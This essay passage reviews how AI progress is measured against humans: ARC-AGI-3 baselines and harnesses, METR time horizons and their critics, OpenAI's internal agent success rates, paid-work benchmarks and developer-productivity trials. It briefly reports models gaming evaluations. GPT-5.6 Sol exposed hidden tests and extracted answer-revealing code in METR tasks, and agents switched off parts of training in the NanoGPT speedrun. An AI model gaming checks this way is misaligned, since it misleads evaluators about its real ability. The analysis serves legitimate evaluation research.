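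Participants rated each answer on a slider instead of choosing one, which may have lowered agreement somewhat. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, given the 88% agreement on simple ethical questions. But Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, and they exempt fields such as mathematics, where an answer can be right regardless of what most people think. Their first recommendation is to use people's actual responses as the standard when testing whether a machine is human-like, meaning that it resembles people in its errors and uncertainty as well as its right answers. By that standard, a model's responses should be split on remarks that people disagree about.

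### A representative sample of adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more thorough way to compare machines with people. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

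Researchers would give a system many private tasks for each faculty, and outsiders would check both the tasks and the results. They would then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. People and machines would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Researchers would then calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. The result is ten percentiles, which describe uneven abilities better than a single score.

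The method assumes that the ten faculties cover what matters and that a test can isolate one of them. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. Leaving adults without a secondary education out of the sample probably raises the human score, and a sample that represents one country wouldn't represent another.

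Most people would fail a test of human-level ability that required scoring above the median on all ten faculties in these profiles. Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring this high can match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But if the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand (½ to the power of ten) would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but surely well below half.

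### Scales for the whole human population

Romero and colleagues want to avoid having to test a new group of people for every benchmark. They would place each question on a scale according to how many people in the world could answer it:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

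The researchers start with public test questions and the success rates of particular groups of people who took them. The questions come from school tests such as PISA and TIMSS, a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, a large British health study and a benchmark of AI reliability. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Language models then estimate how the whole world would do, given the question, its answer, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. The estimate has to allow for age, language, schooling and how much people forget after they leave school.

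This assumes that language models know enough about humanity to correct for a biased sample. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate.

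On TIMSS, which schoolchildren take in dozens of countries, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. So on this more varied test, the models seem to have made the ordering of the questions worse. Using schoolchildren's results to predict how the world's adults would do is much harder, and nobody knows the true answer. Romero and colleagues expect better models to improve the estimates, but warn that the models' Western bias could end up in the scale.

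The project has already shown that questions at the same level can differ greatly in how hard they are for people, depending on what the level measures. For the volume of material a task involves, the best-fitting base was about 32, so only about one person in 33,000 could answer a level 3 question. For knowledge the base was about 5, so about one person in 130 could. For comprehension it was close to 1, so questions the language model rated as harder were hardly any harder for people. After adjusting for such differences, Romero and colleagues find that current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

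Burnell and colleagues' plan seems a safer basis for claiming that machines have reached human level, because it measures people directly. Romero and colleagues' method is cheaper and could be applied to old benchmarks, but so far its human scores are partly estimates from a language model.

### How ARC-AGI-3 defines human performance

ARC-AGI-3 is a good case for looking at these problems together, because its designers took unusual care over the human side of the comparison. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player acts by pressing a few keys or clicking. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the rules.

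The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed it, which is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. The final selection had 135 games. More than half of the participants finished many of them, but a typical person could still fail a good number.

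The human standard for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. A machine that needs twice as many actions gets 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026), and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level is worth a third of the total score.

People who gave up don't affect this standard, so 100% is well above what an average participant would score. Suppose six of ten people complete a level, four in the standard number of actions and two in twice that number. If the other four count as zero, the average for all ten is 45%. A machine that scored 60% would be below the human standard but above the average participant.

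The scoring counts actions but not thinking time, so a machine can reason indefinitely before each move. The foundation paid people for finishing games but offered no bonus for using few actions. However, it stops a machine that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, while people had a time limit instead.

### The rise from 0.50% to 62.7%

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness.

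The foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. Practice may also have helped, because Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private test of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 tied with two other models. It beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

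The foundation had seen signs of practice before. While solving a puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The people in San Francisco were seeing ARC-AGI-3's games for the first time, but models may have trained on thousands of similar games. If so, part of the rise comes from practice rather than the ability to learn something new, and nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is.

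### What help counts as the machine's own

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The test cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

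Extra thinking doesn't seem to explain the difference, since TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. More likely, the Standard harness made the model lose track of what it had already found out.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits making this mistake. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

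The foundation at first refused to use any harness for official scores. It had tested one, built at Duke University by researchers who had seen a few of the games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain their designers' knowledge of particular games, and that models have no trouble perceiving the grids. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the harness let the model run code on its record of past frames, which may have made up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on the benchmark.

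After OpenAI's complaint about Sol, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet was more specific about which setups are acceptable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings if a company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He accepts that companies will then use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost.

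By Chollet's rule, the winning score in the foundation's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest wouldn't count as evidence of general ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. This is higher than Astra's 62.7%, but the contest used a different set of hidden games, and teams could design their systems specially for the benchmark.

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest and customers never use the model alone. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They say the people it is compared with should at least get the same tools.

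Memory of the game is different from a calculator because everyone in the San Francisco test centre could remember their earlier moves and the reasons for them. A machine that keeps its reasoning is therefore playing under conditions closer to theirs, so 99.9% is probably the fairer score for comparing Astra with people, despite the doubt about practice. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with earlier models, because Sol's official score came from the same harness.

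### Human baselines with an AI assistant

Giving people the same tools as the models becomes a problem when those tools include the kind of AI being tested. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses. The model must question a simulated customer about what the business needs, write the software and submit it for testing on new cases. Two people also attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8.

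The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | People with Opus 4.8 available | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.60 | 0.65 |
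| Bank customer service | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, people scored about 0.58 and the model about 0.54. This comparison is very rough because only two people did each task. The two who made slides, for example, scored 0.43 and 0.64. The model's figures also come only from its successful attempts, which makes it look better, and it worked in a different harness from the people.

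Even with a large sample, the difference between these scores would be closer to what a person adds to Opus 4.8 than to the gap between human and machine ability. Part of what people add may come from asking better questions, since they drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure. If people had scored the same as Opus 4.8 overall, we couldn't tell whether they were as good as it was on their own or had let it do the work.

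As assistants improve, an aided baseline will tend to rise with them. Machines could get much better at a job while the measured gap stayed the same, and a critic could wrongly conclude that progress had stalled. An unaided baseline avoids this, but applied scientists who now write most of their code with an assistant may be slower without one than they were a few years ago. A machine could therefore appear to gain on them partly because they are out of practice. The experiment that Kulveit and colleagues propose, with people alone, AI alone and the two together, would at least separate these effects, but AppSci-Bench has no group of people working alone.

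## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

Test scores are useful to an employer only if they predict how well a system does actual work. METR tried to connect the two by expressing a model's ability in hours of skilled human labour, and its chart has become some of the best-known evidence that the gap is closing. But OpenAI and Google now publish data on how AI agents do at the companies' own work, and the results are much worse than the chart suggests.

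### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks, records the successes and failures, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

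chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success depend on the ratio of t to h, so going from one hour to two changes them by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

On METR's original set of tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the curve. The odds of success at 27 minutes are four to one, so (27 / 289)^k = 1/4 and k is about 0.58. The formula gives the other rows in this table.

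| Time a person needs | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| about 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The 95% row is an extrapolation, and real tasks of that length may not follow the curve. But it gives an idea of how much the required success rate matters. Raising the requirement from 50% to 95% might reduce what an employer would give Opus 4.5 from half a day's work to two minutes' work.

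The curve is also flatter than it would be if the model ran the same risk of failing in every minute of work. In that case, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes instead of 27. Length therefore explains only part of what makes a task hard for the model, which fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones.

### The trend and its uncertainty

Lee's list of METR's estimates shows the time horizon at 50% success growing from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

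The trend looks faster the later you start measuring it. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates imply growth of about 3.6 times, 7 times and 17 times a year. METR later corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent estimates by up to about a fifth, and people now usually quote a doubling time of four months.

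Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress, so the estimate can't show whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took people eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model can gain a lot on the chart by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or over-tuning, and gives Opus 4.5 as an example. In January, METR raised the number of long tasks to 31 and the total from 170 to 228. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

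Cheating caused a further problem in June. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. An employer who noticed such attempts would presumably count them as failures.

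### Objections to the tasks and the timings

METR listed ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin goes through them in *Against the METR graph*. Software scores every task automatically. No other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. METR turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score each task that takes a minute or more. On the messier half of these tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

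He has a point about the level of ability, but those models date from early 2025 or before. METR also found in its original paper that scores on messier tasks were rising about as fast as scores on tidy ones. So the chart could overstate what a model can do in an office and still show roughly how fast models are improving.

Witkin is harsher about the human timings. METR recruited skilled engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks. Its timings for the 97 tasks that make up most of the chart between one minute and several hours come from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin also suspects that paying the engineers by the hour, at $50 to $100, gave them a reason to work slowly.

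METR reduced the incentive to work slowly by offering bonuses for success and for beating everyone else's time. On a task that takes four hours on average, an engineer paid $100 an hour would earn an extra $100 by dawdling for an hour, but would risk losing a $400 bonus for being the fastest.

The small sample is a more serious problem, but it also mostly affects the level. If the engineers took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong too if the error grew with the length of the task. That may happen, because fewer people finish the hardest tasks and METR excludes failed attempts when it calculates the times.

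Contamination can affect the trend more directly. Witkin identified 35 of the suite's task families. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Newer models have had more opportunity to learn from this material, so some of their advantage over older models could come from memorization.

Many readers misunderstand METR's time-horizon measure. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind it, clarified its limits in METR's *Notes*. A five-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people five hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes, so the figure doesn't mean it can work unattended for five hours. Kwa also warned that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. A software horizon is therefore little guide to how long a task a model could handle in, say, video editing, and no guide to what share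 of a job it could take over.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and presents results from public models on work that matters for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the new suite has tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

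Models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

MIT Technology Review attributes models' gains in code and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when software can immediately check which attempts succeeded. There is no such check for a new research direction, and it may take months to find out whether it was any good.

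I put more weight on the first result than the second because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and know which ones they would use.

 

Even so, researchers discard many of their own ideas, so the share of AI designs that staff found useful should be compared with the share of human designs that the same staff would have found useful. The standard for the philosophical arguments is presumably other people's judgement, which gives humans an advantage, as it did in the tests of social judgement that Ying and colleagues examined.

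Kapoor, a main proponent of the tests-only view, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. They fit his view, but they come from a few tasks, and models have done badly on many tests at first and later overtaken people.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has a different source of evidence, the tasks its researchers give AI agents in their work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

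A second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from November 18, estimates how often the agents succeed without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So a system that can do some tasks lasting days when a person directs it still fails on most half-day tasks when it works alone.

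The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The figures for answering questions and building environments come from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
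| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

These results show that being easy to check isn't enough to make a task easy for an agent. Software can easily check whether inference code runs and how fast, yet the agents did worst at writing it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the same pattern in broader categories, with 69% for communication and 58% for analysis against 43% for research infrastructure. That gap may exist because the communication tasks were shorter, or because researchers are more forgiving of a mediocre summary than of code that crashes.

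The rise since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that part of it may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate could rise without any change in the model if researchers learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it, or fall even though the model has improved if they come to trust agents with harder work. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem, which is the main reason to keep using one.

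An agent can be worth having even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and it takes 20 minutes to hand it over and check the result. With a 46% success rate, the researcher saves 83 minutes on average and spends 20, a net gain of about an hour. If checking took 90 minutes, she would lose time. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value the agents so highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 of them, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. (It was a hypothetical question, and nobody had to fire a colleague.)

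People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some who worked on the early stage of training said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

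### Naam's comparison of the chart with company data

Naam argues that the company data show the popular charts are badly wrong. He compares time horizons at 80% success. Since METR hasn't published horizons for all the latest models, he estimates them from each model's score on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon he derives from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one he derives from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons in AI 2027, a well-known 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

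His figures imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By his calculation, the estimated 26.7-hour horizon of the best models on September 1 is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's two length bands gives a similar result at 80% success but a very different one at 50%. It fits METR's curve to the bands' success rates, treating every task in a band as if it were the length of the band's middle, about 2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 hours for the other.

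| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the internal horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but at 80% success it hardly changed. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore depends a lot on which success rate he uses.

The 80% figure is also the less trustworthy of the two, because neither band has a success rate anywhere near 80%. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes instead of 16. A lower success rate on long tasks would make the fitted curve steeper, which would make the agents look better on short ones. Data on shorter tasks would fix this.

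Comparing success rates at the same task length avoids the extrapolation. On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 58% of 2.8-hour tasks and 48% of 5.7-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% and 35% in October 2026, nearly a year after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The shortfall is real, but a lag of about a year sounds much smaller than a factor of 33. Even a factor of 33 is a lag of only about 20 months for something that doubles every four months.

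Naam's addendum discusses three objections, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Converting an ECI score into hours adds error, particularly for models whose horizons lie beyond METR's longest tasks. But neither the comparison with Opus 4.5 nor the ratios for AI 2027 use the ECI, so this objection can't explain the whole difference.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Its best public model led Astra by five ECI points in November, which is about four months of progress, or one doubling of the time horizon, and would account for a factor of two. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but Naam complains that the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Anthropic redacted the best evidence in METR's report. But the factors of 33 and 41 compare each company's internal results with estimates for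 matching models, so Anthropic's lead has little effect on them.

The most damaging objection seems to be that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil, because the idea is wrong, the data don't exist or the instructions make no sense. Most of METR's tasks, by contrast, have been completed by at least one person. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On Opus 4.5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about 2.5, with no change in the model's ability. The 50% horizon would fall only from 289 minutes to 157.

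OpenAI's time estimates may also be for a researcher who already knows the company's code, while METR's engineers were usually new to their tasks. In METR's original paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If familiarity makes OpenAI's estimates differ from METR's by that much, the factor of 33 falls to between 2 and 7. On the other hand, researchers probably delegate the tasks they expect agents to do well, which makes the company figures look better than they would for a random sample of the work.

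The two measures share a unit but aren't directly comparable. Naam is right that METR's horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. He is less convincing when he treats the ratio as a measure of how wrong the trend is.

### Tests built on paid work

Another approach is to give an AI work that people are paid to do and have someone judge the result. Performance ranges from nearly matching professionals to failing almost completely, depending on how much of the work the test includes.

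GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, provides some of the most favourable evidence that gains carry over. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their own solutions. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. By December, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

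Ethan Mollick's One Useful Thing post *The twilight of the chatbots* describes GDPval scores as rising faster than exponentially. That can't go on for long, because the scores are win rates, which can't exceed 100%.

AI did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. The test consists of 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files and the work a paid freelancer delivered. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither test's 2025 scores reflect current ability. But GDPval came out only a month before the Remote Labor Index, so the difference between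 their results needs an explanation.

Gains on tests can be slow to show up in real work, partly because errors compound over a long job. If a project has ten independent parts, raising an agent's success rate on each from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the whole project from about 11% to 60%. Scores on whole projects can therefore stay close to zero for years while the agent improves, and then rise quickly. A low score on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that an agent can't replace a freelancer today, but we can't infer much from it about how long that will last.

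The standard of success differs too. An agent could win 70% of GDPval's comparisons and still produce unusable work in the other 30%. An employer would care how bad those losses were, but a win rate doesn't measure that. GDPval also gives the model a clear assignment with the relevant material attached, so somebody has already done the work of the "decide" layer in Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of visual and audio work, and language models are weaker at that than at documents.

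Epoch AI ran a test that was closer to hiring an AI. Mantell and Stewart report that Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

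Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but no model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The leading closed models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models had trouble even with the well-defined tasks.

This test is the most recent of the three and used some of the best public models, so it deserves the most weight as evidence of current abilities, despite having only 11 tasks. But its conditions were rather strict, and a new employee with one attempt and nobody to ask might also hand in inadequate work. The judges work at Epoch AI and were assessing whether machines could do their own jobs, which is a reason to blind the judging, as GDPval does.

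Epoch AI has also published a much more impressive result. According to Mollick, it found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours, built a software package that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model's usage cost $251. Epoch still wouldn't hire a newer model as a researcher, most likely because someone had specified exactly what the software should do, whereas much of a researcher's job is working out what to do.

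### The gap in money

A success rate ignores what the work costs. METR's "expenditure horizon" is an attempt to measure the gap between people and machines in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains it as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The measure includes labour, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments. It also records how much the agent improved something, not only whether it passed.

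METR estimated how much human work goes into progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement. It calculated from these that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, with most of that time spent on ideas that don't work. At $150 an hour, that costs about $2,500.

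METR then let six models work on the problem alone, starting from an already highly optimised version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and with $3,300 a person would be expected to make training about 1.3% faster. Agents tend to find the cheap improvements quickly and then stall, while people continue to make progress.

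The human cost of a 1% gain is very uncertain, as METR says, and it strongly affects the estimate of the agents' horizons. A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At $2,500 each, they would have cost nearly $900,000, but METR puts the total human effort at about $250,000. Perhaps the early gains were much cheaper than the recent ones. If the current human cost is below $2,500, the agents' horizons are shorter than METR estimated, and if it is above $2,500, they are longer.

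The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to it. He or she praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5, but described most of the rest as adjusting settings. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so these horizons are probably out of date.

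Companies clearly think agents are worth paying for at budgets much larger than $3,300. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and that the heaviest users used about $23,000 worth. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the real cost is lower. Its researchers also direct the agents and discard what fails, whereas METR's agents worked alone.

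METR expects that people who use agents wisely could do better for the money than either people or agents alone. But it also notes that in its earlier work, people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. To find out which is true of AI research, it would like a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

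## Whether people misjudge AI progress, and in which direction

In a METR experiment, 16 programmers worked both with and without AI. They thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. Forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. These findings are compatible because judging how much a current tool helps is different from predicting how much better later tools will be.

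### Programmers who overrated their speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested the AI tools of February to June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, using it was optional, and the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

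The trial measured the effect of AI as a change in working time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their work took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The measured time had increased by 19%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

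The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed these developers only slightly. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% speedup they estimated, so the trial is better evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than of how large the effect was. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their code extremely well, and most of them had never used Cursor before.

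### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable.

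The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others did unrelated work while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

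One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 without it. Suppose someone has one task like that and eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%. With AI, the eight small tasks take 15.2 hours instead of 16 and the big one takes 2 instead of 20, so the total falls from 36 hours to 17.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the big task, the trial finds a saving of 5%. (The 52% may be too generous, since without AI the developer might never have bothered with the big task.)

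METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up now. Their refusal to work without it doesn't prove this, because the developers in the first trial were also confident that AI sped them up, and they were wrong.

People's estimates of their own gains are now much higher. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of three has tripled her speed but gained little if her project hardly needed a dashboard.

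Seven respondents said on at least two measures that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

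All this is a reason to be cautious about the twelvefold gain reported by users of Anthropic's best internal model. But METR knows of only one study that compares people's estimates with an experiment on the same people, the trial of 16 developers. The tools those developers used are now obsolete, so we don't know whether programmers still overrate AI's help as much.

### Why fluent answers seem more reliable than they are

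A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, so a clear and confident report is weaker evidence of knowledge from a model than from a colleague. It is hard for a person to write such a report without knowing the subject.

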